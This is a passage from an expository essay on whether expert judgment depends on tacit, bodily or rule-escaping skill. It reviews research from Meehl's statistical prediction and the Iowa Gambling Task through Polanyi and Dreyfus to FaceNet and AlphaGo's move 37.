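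Doctors who enjoyed analytical thinking felt alarm more often, while faith in intuition made no measurable difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gut feeling and reasoning are opposed.

### Meehl's challenge

None of these studies tested whether a formula could have done better. The American psychologist Paul Meehl raised that question in 1954 in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he reviewed twenty studies of outcomes such as academic success and parole violations. Each compared predictions that skilled people made in their heads with those of a statistical method, which combined facts according to a fixed rule. The statistical methods did as well as the people or better in all but one or so of the studies. Kahneman later recalled that clinical psychologists reacted "with hostility and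 disbelief."

William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, people were clearly more accurate in eight, and the other 65 were close to a tie. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes this as a small but consistent advantage (d = 0.12, about an eighth of a standard deviation). Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar gap among mental health practitioners in 2006. The gap is larger in hiring, where Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported in 2013 that combining the same information about applicants by formula, rather than by expert impression, improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

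Critics objected that the experts had often worked from files and so could not use their eyes and ears. But in Grove's analysis, experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview. Kahneman watched his officer candidates in person and still predicted badly. Critics also said that a formula describes groups, whereas a clinician treats one person. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied in 1989 that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still care whether the gun held one bullet or five.

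Meehl himself raised a better objection. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which includes no term for broken legs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this but argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions, and that their corrections do more harm than good overall. Even if that is right, some exceptions may be real and visible only to a person on the scene.

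Practitioners have been slow to adopt formulas. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* suggests that many do not realize their own decisions could be better, so the research seems irrelevant to them.

### Doctors against medical scores

Doctors have done better against formulas in direct comparisons at the bedside. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, studied 444 adults with signs of infection at a hospital in Basel. After a brief look at each patient, before any blood test or scan, a senior doctor rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10.

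The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a bacterial infection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. The doctors reached 0.87, compared with 0.76 for the best blood marker, C-reactive protein, and 0.65 for a standard early warning score based on measurements such as pulse and temperature.

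That is an impressive result for a first impression, but the comparison favored the doctors. Their impressions were compared only with single tests and with scores designed to measure urgency, and nobody combined these into a formula for detecting bacterial infection. The doctors could also see the vital signs and the history that the triage nurse had taken.

The same doctors were poor at estimating the probability of death. They judged that 82 patients had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days, but only 16 of them (about 20%) died. The doctors had some ability to tell which patients were in more danger (discrimination), but their probabilities did not match how often patients died (poor calibration).

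*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviews 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions of how patients would fare with those of formulas. The median AUC, which measures how well predictions separate patients who have an outcome from those who don't, was 0.73 for the formulas and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the formulas and 35 favoured the doctors. In the four studies that compared calibration, or how closely predicted risks matched actual rates, the formulas did better. All but two of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so the near-tie is uncertain.

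For diagnosis, *A systematic review of studies comparing diagnostic clinical* (2015) likewise concludes that formulas are rarely better than doctors. The two often differ mainly in their threshold for diagnosing disease, so the method that clears more patients usually also misses more disease.

These reviews are mostly consistent with Meehl and Grove. Many of Meehl's comparisons tested whether a person or a formula was better at combining the same facts. A doctor at the bedside also collects facts, including some that a short score leaves out. Some researchers therefore propose that people should choose and observe the cues, and a formula should combine them.

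A Belgian rule for detecting serious infection in children combines a doctor's hunch with three other checks. It has four questions: whether the doctor feels that something is wrong, whether the child is short of breath, whether the temperature is very high, and whether the child is a toddler with diarrhoea. A yes to any of them counts as a warning. Any computer can apply the rule, but only after a doctor has answered the first question. Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues (2015), in *Validating a decision tree for serious infection*, tested the rule on more than 8,000 new episodes of illness. In general practice, it caught all 11 serious infections, including four that doctors had missed at first, and flagged 17% to 23% of children, depending on the temperature chosen. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 71.5%. In hospital clinics and emergency departments, the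 rule missed too many infections to rule them out safely.

### What a simple formula misses

Psychologists have a way of measuring how much of a judge's skill a simple formula captures. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person sees the world only through cues, as if through a lens. Suppose that a nurse rates how ill each of a hundred babies is, working from recorded cues such as temperature and heart rate, and that researchers later learn how ill each baby really was. They fit two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One predicts the babies' true condition from the cues, and the other predicts the nurse's ratings from the same cues. In the form that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, the lens model equation is

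r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

All the terms are correlations, for which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none:

- r is the nurse's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the truth.
- Rₑ measures how well the first formula predicts the truth.
- Rₛ measures how well the second formula predicts her ratings, and so how consistently she behaves like a linear formula.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the right weights.
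- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, meaning the part of the truth that the first misses and the part of her ratings that the second misses.

C measures any skill the nurse has that a simple formula misses. It rises when she rates a baby as more ill than her usual weighting of the cues would suggest and the baby really is more ill than the cues suggest. If her departures from the formula come only from moods and slips, C will be close to zero.

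If G = 0.9, Rₑ = Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0.1, the first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the nurse's accuracy is about 0.61. A formula fitted to her own ratings applies her weights consistently, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second part disappears. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The formula is more accurate than the nurse because removing her inconsistency adds more accuracy than losing her little extra insight takes away. She would be more accurate than the formula only if C were more than 0.4.

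This happens with real judges. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that models of 29 clinicians were, on average, slightly better than the clinicians at telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a personality questionnaire. In 1979 Dawes collected several such results and added two cruder kinds of formula. One used random weights with the right sign, and the other weighted every cue equally. The figures are average correlations with the truth.

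| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Success in graduate school | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The judges' weights were not especially useful, since random weights did about as well or better. It helped to know which cues to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and to apply them the same way every time.

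In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth combined lens model results from 249 tasks. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.56, and G and Rₛ were both about 0.8. C averaged around 0.1 or less, which would put the worked example near the typical case. In 2013, Esther Kaufmann and colleagues corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error. This raised the estimates of judges' skill but also strengthened the case for replacing judges with their models.

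A low C is evidence that experts usually don't have much insight beyond what simple rules capture. But many of these experiments gave people a list of cues on paper, which removed anything they might have smelled, felt or heard, so they couldn't measure what a nurse gains by standing next to the baby. C is also an average over cases, so spotting one broken leg in a thousand would barely change it, even if that case mattered more than all the others.

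A high C also doesn't show that a skill is bodily or beyond computation. It could come from a combination of recorded cues, like the ones Militello's nurses looked for, which a more complicated formula could include. It could also come from private information, which can be tested for separately. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch compared statistical models with managers' forecasts of catalogue sales and discount coupon use. In all five companies, averaging the model's forecast with the manager's was more accurate than using either one alone. The managers evidently contributed something those models lacked, which may just have been knowledge of what was in fashion.

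## Does the body take part in judging?

Some family doctors felt their stomach lurch when they suspected cancer. The lurch may have helped them judge, or it may have followed a judgment the brain had already made, as a blush follows embarrassment. The doctors could not tell which, because in both cases they would feel the lurch before they put their suspicion into words.

Even if the eyes and ears deliver all the facts, the body could matter to judgment in three ways. A person may need a body to *acquire* a skill of judging but not to use it later. In that case, the skill should be impaired in people who never had the relevant bodily activity, but not in people who lose it after learning. The body may instead supply a replaceable *signal* that improves the judgment. People who lose that signal should then judge somewhat worse or find a way to compensate. Or bodily activity may be *part of*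 the judging, in which case people who lose it should lose the ability to judge.

### Damasio's patients

The best-known theory of a bodily signal comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. His patient EVR had a brain tumour and had lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, as a result. EVR did at least as well as other people on tests of memory, attention, reasoning and social knowledge, but he could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that later tests of EVR and similar patients found weak bodily reactions to emotional material. Damasio inferred that this emotional loss caused their bad decisions.

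According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body), a person who considers an option has a bodily reaction to it, based on how similar choices turned out before. The reaction marks the option as promising or dangerous, and the person then thinks through only the promising ones. The person may be unaware of the reaction. Damasio illustrated the idea with a squirrel that does not weigh its options: "He saw the cat, was jolted by the body state, and ran."

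The theory has two versions of the jolt. In the "body loop", the heart, gut or muscles change and the brain senses the change. In the "as-if loop", the brain represents the change it expects, without waiting for the body to produce it.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa, led in this work by Antoine Bechara, tested the theory with a card game. A player receives $2,000 in play money and takes cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The player knows that some decks are worse than others but not which ones, and doesn't know that the game ends after 100 cards.

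| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing A and B.

In 1996 the Iowa group also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. After a while, healthy players began to sweat a little more before taking a card from a bad deck than from a good one. The patients reacted after wins and losses, but showed no such reaction before taking a card.

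The most famous result came a year later, when Bechara and colleagues stopped ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game. The healthy players seemed to favour the good decks, and to sweat more before choosing the bad ones, while they still had no idea how the game worked. About three in ten of them never worked it out but played normally, while half the patients worked it out and still chose badly. The group concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does."

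### What the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The Iowa researchers had asked the players to tell all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. Players with a half-formed idea might easily have kept it to themselves.

So Maia and McClelland gave the original questions to 20 students and a much more detailed set to another 20. The second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on. The researchers also changed the definition of a good choice, judging each one by the cards the player had seen so far, because the $100 decks pay best early in the game, before their heavy losses arrive.

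From the first questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the two best decks, and they did so more reliably than they chose from it. Almost every player who chose well could also give estimates of wins and losses that would justify the choice. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 data on choices made before players had any hunch were not statistically significant.

This does not prove that the players used what they knew. The same memories might separately guide their choices and their answers to a researcher's questions. Maia and McClelland also did not measure skin responses. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) did, and found that after about 40 cards, most players knew enough to choose well. Before then, their skin responses ahead of a choice did not differ between good and bad decks.

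The card game is also an odd place to look for tacit knowledge, because it gives players advantages that a nurse looking at a grey baby lacks. Players have as long as they like, they see the results as numbers, and they need only watch the losses because each deck always pays the same amount.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They said their central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person is aware of them, and that it had never been about unconsciousness. Dunn and colleagues considered this a retreat that made the theory hard to distinguish from its rivals.

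The reply made one strong point. Patients who could name the bad decks kept choosing them, so perhaps emotion turns knowledge into action. But Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a simpler explanation. In the original game, the bad decks look excellent at first, and deck B pays $100 again and again before its first loss of $1,250. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early attraction, patients with the same brain damage did about as well as healthy players. The patients seem to have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay, and a missing warning from the body isn't needed to explain that.

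Reviewers still disagree about the theory. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, from March 2025, presents it as the view that emotion precedes and contributes to explicit knowledge. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, from May 2025, calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion "rather overwhelming".

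### What sweat measures

The skin response may not indicate which deck is better. In the original game, the bad decks also have the biggest wins and losses. In 2002, Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. The response seems to follow how much a card might win or lose rather than whether the deck is worth choosing.

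Damasio's group answered that a marker can encourage as well as alarm. That may be true, but a player who feels only a jolt would need another signal to know whether to draw from the deck or avoid it, and the group had not found one.

Many people also learn the game without a larger skin response before bad choices. In 2004, Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a modified version. Only the good players had this response. The moderate players learned to choose well without it, though their bodies may have reacted in ways that nobody measured. In an experiment with rhesus monkeys, the skin response came after the animal had decided and was waiting for the reward. If the same is true of human players, some of the responses that seemed to guide their choices were only anticipation of the result.

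### Traders and their heartbeats

Financial traders often credit their gut feelings, and they make decisions that matter more to them than play money. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, studied 18 men at a hedge fund who held their positions for a few hours at most, and often for only seconds. Each man sat at rest and silently counted the heartbeats he could feel, without touching his pulse, over six periods of 25 to 50 seconds. A sensor recorded the true number. If *a* is the actual number of beats and *e* the trader's estimate, his score was

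100 × (1 − |a − e| ÷ m)

where m is the mean of a and e. A trader who felt 40 beats out of 50 would score about 78, which was also the traders' average (78.2). A comparison group of 48 men of similar age, mostly students, averaged 66.9.

Traders with better scores had made more money over the previous year. The scores accounted for 27% of the variation in profits among 16 of the men, after the researchers left out a manager with no profits of his own and one trader who had earned far more than the rest. The scores also accounted for 34% of the variation in how long the men had been trading. Traders with up to four years' experience averaged 68.7, much like the students, while those with more than eight averaged 85.3.

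Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders who sense their bodies poorly lose money and leave. However, "survival" in their title means the number of years each man had worked so far. They tested each man once and did not track who left. Years of trading might improve a person's score, or success might pay for gym visits that slow the pulse and so raise the score. They thought this second explanation credible but less likely, because the scores still predicted profits after they adjusted for heart rate and body mass. They accept that their study could not establish a cause.

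A person can do well on the counting test without feeling a single heartbeat. A man with a pulse of 64 has 48 heartbeats in 45 seconds. If he counts the seconds instead and answers 45, he scores 94. Among the 14 traders with the relevant measurements, those with slower hearts scored higher. Some may have been counting seconds, which works better for a slow pulse because it is closer to one beat a second, or slow heartbeats may be easier to feel. Knowing about hearts was evidently not enough to do well, since the 16 medical students in the comparison group averaged only 65.9.

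A second test made this kind of guessing useless. The traders heard ten tones and had to say whether these coincided with their heartbeats or came three tenths of a second late. Their results were unrelated to their counting scores, their profits or their years in the job. Most people find this test very hard and score around 60%, so it may not be sensitive enough to detect differences between traders. Still, two tests that supposedly measure the same ability should agree more closely.

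Findings about the heart itself also conflict. In London, the more profitable traders had less variation in the time between heartbeats, but *Heart Rate Variability and Decision-Making* (2021) associates good play in the Iowa game with more variation at rest.

The economist Peter Bossaerts thinks that the trader study would deserve little confidence on its own but makes sense in the light of brain research. Bossaerts (2021), in *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, concentrates on the anterior insula, a part of the cortex involved in becoming aware of the body's state. It tends to be larger in people who are good at detecting their heartbeat. In a laboratory market with a price bubble, activity there predicted which participants would get out in time. It also responds when a result is more extreme than expected. If σ is the size of the price movement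 that a trader expects and *e* is how far the price actually departs from its average, this surprise is

e² − σ²

A trader who expects movements of about 1% and sees one of 3% has a surprise of 3² − 1² = 8. Economists use nearly the same expression to update their forecasts of how volatile a market will be.

For Bossaerts, this shows that emotion is part of rational calculation. It also weakens the *Financial Times*'s conclusion from the trader study that gut feeling would one day let people beat trading programs. A trader may get this information through a faster heartbeat, but a spreadsheet can calculate the same number.

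### Playing with fewer signals from the body

Correlations like these cannot show whether bodily signals improve decisions. A better test is to study people whose brains receive fewer of these signals. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the Iowa game to people with complete spinal cord injuries at the neck. The researchers expected riskier play, but the patients chose much the same cards as healthy people and won about as much. Their brains still received some bodily information through hormones and the vagus nerve, which connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord.

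People with pure autonomic failure are harder for Damasio to explain. In this disease, which begins in middle age, the nerves that automatically control functions such as heart rate and sweating stop working. Heims and colleagues, in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), found that these patients played the Iowa game normally, recognised facial expressions and understood social situations. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions to people. The study had just six patients, according to Dunn and colleagues, but the patients chose the good decks more often than the comparison group did, so the study is unlikely to have missed a serious handicap.

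A little evidence suggests that the body does take part. Bechara's group reported that 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves played the game slightly worse than healthy people, but as of 2006 it had published this only in conference summaries. In another experiment, patients with implants that stimulated the vagus nerve improved more during the game when the stimulation was on, but did no better overall.

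Supporters of the theory can explain the failures by saying that another channel, such as the muscles of the face, was still open, or that the as-if loop took over. Dunn and colleagues object that no practical experiment could close every channel at once, which makes the theory very hard to disprove. The as-if loop also changes what the theory implies about machines. If the brain usually bypasses the body, as *Unconscious knowledge* describes Damasio's view, then a stored estimate of how a choice would feel guides that choice. A program has no body, but it can store an estimate of how well each option has turned out. This leaves open whether such an estimate could matter to a program, which has nothing to lose.

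On this evidence, a bodily signal may help some people to choose, but they can choose well with much less of it.

### Recognising what hands do

Other researchers make the stronger claim that bodily activity is part of perceiving what someone else is doing. When we watch a person wave, the parts of our brain that would control our own waving become active. According to motor simulation theories, we understand the gesture by imitating it internally. The discovery of mirror neurons in macaques inspired these theories. These brain cells respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees the action performed.

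In eight experiments, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016, *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*) found that people born without arms or hands could recognise, anticipate and remember hand actions about as well as anyone else. These people can't silently imitate a wave, because they have never controlled the limbs involved. The result suggests that silent imitation isn't essential for understanding what other people's hands are doing.

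They even shared a common illusion, in which most people see a moving arm as slightly ahead of where it really is, but only if a real arm could comfortably get there. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that viewers silently imitate the movement. People also take longer to say whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand if the position would be awkward for their own hand. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) reports the same delays even in a man born without arms.

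Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found a limit to this. In 2016 they had concluded that vision alone was enough even with very poor images, because two of the people they tested had done well with them. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three people and compared all eight with 27 people with ordinary limbs. In clear videos of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar, the eight needed no more footage than the others to recognise the action. The researchers then showed an actor only as 12 points of light at his main joints.

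| Actions shown as points of light | People born without typical arms | People with typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 arm actions, such as fishing | 10 recognised | 14 recognised |
| 20 other actions, such as walking backward | 18 recognised | 17 recognised |

The figures are medians, and the first column leaves out one participant who also had no legs. That participant did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised almost all of the arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions were not difficult in themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently copying an unclear movement keeps it in memory while the viewer works out what it is. So being able to make a movement helps a viewer recognise it, but only when the picture is poor.

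People born without arms might have compensated by developing unusually good vision, and everyone else might still rely on imitation. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020), which found that some people born with paralysed faces read expressions efficiently, concedes that such compensation is possible. But it would not explain the patient J.R., who grew up with a working body before a disease destroyed much of the brain's system for controlling movement. Over three years, J.R. had more and more trouble performing actions but recognised them as quickly and accurately as before.

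### Sentences about handing over a pen

Researchers have made similar claims about language. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand toward or away from the body. People started moving sooner when the direction matched the sentence, as when they reached toward themselves after reading that Art had handed them the pen. The difference was 155 milliseconds in an average response of about 1.8 seconds. This "action-sentence compatibility effect" became standard evidence that people understand a sentence by simulating the action it describes.

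Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large effort to repeat a version of the experiment. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, analysed the responses of 1,278 people at 18 laboratories, having published their plan in advance. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer to them or farther away. Native English speakers took this long, in milliseconds, to let go:

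| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement toward the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The times for matching directions (top left and bottom right) add up to the same total as the other two. If the effect were real, the matching times would be clearly shorter. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

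*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a 2023 consensus paper, objects that the procedure was complicated and that the average may conceal two groups, one showing the effect and the other its reverse. Two such groups may exist, but the theory did not predict a reverse effect, and testing this explanation would require predicting beforehand which people will show which effect. Morey and colleagues themselves warn against giving up on embodied theories of language, since brain scans also show activity in motor areas when people read about actions. Yet this activity could be a result of understanding the sentence, since someone who has understood the word "kick" may well go on to think of kicking.

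So far, evidence about hands, faces and sentences gives little support to the claim that bodily activity is part of judging. The people who would lack something essential to judging if the claim were true mostly understand what they see.

### Learning with a body

These results don't show that people could have learned to judge without a body. Before their autonomic failure, the patients had spent decades with a normally working heart and gut, learning which sorts of choices end badly. Heims and colleagues suggest that habits established in those years may have protected them. Nobody has shown how a person who had never had such bodily signals would play the Iowa game.

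Some results do connect bodily reactions with learning. In 2003, Suzuki and colleagues found that the players who improved most at a Japanese version of the game were those whose skin reacted more strongly *after* they saw the result of a choice. In the 2013 experiment too, players who later worked out the game had reacted more strongly to losses from the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad. A strong reaction to a loss might help players remember it, although people who pay closer attention would probably both sweat more and learn more. Crone and colleagues, however, found that good and poor players reacted alike to losses.

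How much a learner needs a body also depends on what they are learning. Nobody can learn to balance a bicycle without a body, because moving the body is part of the skill. But people born without arms have learned to recognise guitar playing and fishing just by watching. Chick sexers have to learn with their hands, to expose the bead, and with their eyes, to judge its shape.

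## Does judgment escape every set of rules, and do neural networks change the answer?

The oldest argument against machine judgment is about rules rather than the body. Michael Polanyi put it to Alan Turing in person on 27 October 1949, when the University of Manchester's philosophy department held a discussion about minds and computing machines. Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, published the statement Polanyi had written for the discussion.

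Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal procedure can do, which is to handle symbols according to exact rules. He then took a passage from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and turned it against machines. The argument has five steps:

1. A rule does not apply itself. Someone has to judge whether the case at hand falls under it.
2. Another rule might say when to apply the first one, but someone would then have to judge how to apply that rule too.
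3. Adding rules never brings this to an end, so skill in applying rules must rest on something that is not a rule. Kant called it judgment, "a special talent which cannot be taught, but must be practised".
4. A machine does nothing but follow rules.
5. So no machine can have judgment.

Ryle had used a similar regress four years earlier to attack a picture of the human mind, and Polanyi added the claim about machines. His main example was the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had repeatedly tried to make judges apply the legal code strictly, without discretion. Judges' interpretations accumulated anyway, because no code can include instructions for applying it to every local case. Polanyi thought that scientists, too, had no formal test for deciding which conclusions to draw from experience.

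He also had a mathematical argument, which he considered conclusive. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could list leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. Polanyi pointed out that by reflecting on Gödel's proof, we can see that such a statement is true, add it to the axioms, and repeat the process forever. He concluded that only a mind could do this. The mathematician Max Newman answered at the meeting that a definite rule generates the extra statements, so a machine could produce them too. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper. Someone, possibly Turing, made much the same objection as Newman in the margin of Polanyi's statement.

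### Turing's answer

Polanyi told the meeting that people can fully specify a machine but not a mind. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes taken by a member of the department, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. If so, failing to find the rules behind a skill is poor evidence that there are none. Polanyi answered that experiments cannot settle a logical problem. He moved the dispute from what machines can do to what deserves to be called a person, arguing that accepting someone as a person means accepting that some of their functions are unspecified.

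Another of Turing's remarks bears directly on the five steps. Whether a person adds up numbers on a blackboard consciously or by habit, they are unaware of what their nerve cells are doing. The nerve cells may keep to exact rules, but they don't consult any, so nobody has to judge how to apply those rules. The same is true of a computer's circuits.

The claim that a machine only follows rules therefore confuses keeping to a rule with consulting one. Polanyi's regress, like Ryle's, arises only for consulting. Still, in 1949 the only known way to give a machine a skill was for somebody to work out the rules and write them down, and the argument has more force against machines built that way.

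### Dreyfus and the frame problem

Hubert Dreyfus developed this criticism in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and AI*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He focused less on how to apply a rule than on how to recognise the situation it applies to. Suppose a program has one rule for dinner parties (bring a bottle of wine) and another for restaurants (buy one there). It must recognise the situation before it can choose a rule. A programmer can list the features of a dinner party, such as candles and guests, but these matter only in some settings. The program must therefore recognise the setting too, which raises the same problem again. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. He thought that people avoid it because their goals, bodies and culture already give them a sense of what is going on.

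Engineers had met a related difficulty, which they called the frame problem. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that reasons in formal logic and has two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Object A is red and in the house. The program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the program can prove only that it is in the garden, because these rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

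The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require nearly M × N such rules. With 100 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 20,000. It would be much simpler to have the program assume that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because the assumption has an open-ended list of exceptions, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. For example, moving an object changes its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. Researchers spent years devising logics in which new facts can cancel old conclusions, and by the late 1990s they had more or less solved the technical problem.

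Philosophers saw a harder problem behind it. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea. Its memory contains many facts about the kitchen, and it has to decide which to update.

| Stored fact | Does it need changing? |
|---|---|
| The cup is in the cupboard | Yes |
| The spoon is in the cupboard | Only if it was resting in the cup |
| The teapot is on the table | No |
| The kitchen is at 20 °C | No |
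| Something is covering the shelf | Yes, but it matters only if the job is to clean the cupboard |

A robot with five facts can check them all every time it moves its arm, but one that knew as much as a person would have to go through an enormous list. Many programs therefore update only the facts that their task directly involves. A robot programmed this way would be wrong about the spoon, but people make that kind of mistake too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that pointing to human mistakes doesn't explain how to draw the line between what to check and what to ignore. He compared this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. Fodor thought that anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, so nobody can draw the line in advance.

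Fast search does not remove the difficulty. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for the two together.

### What the argument established

The history of hand-written programs fits Dreyfus's criticism well. In the 1980s, companies and laboratories built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, recounts that these systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Hand-written programs did best where a programmer could decide in advance which facts might matter, as in chess, where a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus.

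So the argument explained well why people could not write down common sense. It did not prove that no list of rules could capture it, since a programmer could always reply that the regress of contexts stops somewhere. It also did not apply to any machine that could learn what is relevant without a programmer stating it.

### Learning to recognise a face

*Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) traces neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt. He thought intelligent behaviour would probably be hard to formalise, so researchers should instead automate the way a network of nerve cells learns.

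Face recognition shows how this works. FaceNet, a neural network that Google researchers described in 2015, turns each photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. At first the lists are meaningless. In training, the network receives three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. The training program measures how far apart the lists are and calculates an error:

error = (distance between the two photographs of the same person) − (distance to the other person) + 0.2

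If the result is negative, the error counts as zero. Suppose the (squared) distance between two photographs of Anna is 0.25, and the distance from the first of them to a photograph of Ben is 0.05. The network has placed Anna's first photograph closer to Ben's than to her other one, and the error is 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.40. The training program works out whether slightly increasing each of the network's millions of adjustable numbers would raise or lower the error, and shifts each number a little in the direction that lowers it. If the distances later become 0.05 and 0.40, the error is zero, and the program moves on to other faces.

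After training on many millions of photographs, the network gives similar lists of numbers to pictures of the same person, even for people who were not in the training photographs. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same face, FaceNet was right more than 99% of the time. Its designers wrote rules for measuring the error and adjusting the network, but none of those rules mentions an eye or a nose. By contrast, the police file that Polanyi described started from a list of features.

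Kant said that people acquire judgment through practice, and training a neural network is a kind of practice with correction. So Polanyi was wrong to infer, in 1949, that nobody could build a faculty into a machine if people cannot teach it.

### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players often choose a move because it looks right. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

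DeepMind had trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to choose which lines of play to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

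AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game placed a stone further from the edge than players thought sensible at that stage. Some commentators took it for a mistake. Lee left the room, then spent about 12 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing this move at about one in 10,000, but its evaluation favoured the move, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

Nobody had given AlphaGo a rule that recommended the move, and it had no body with which to feel that the move was right. But it also looked ahead extensively, so it didn't rely on intuition alone. The fire commanders also combined intuition with looking ahead, although AlphaGo compared many more options than they did.

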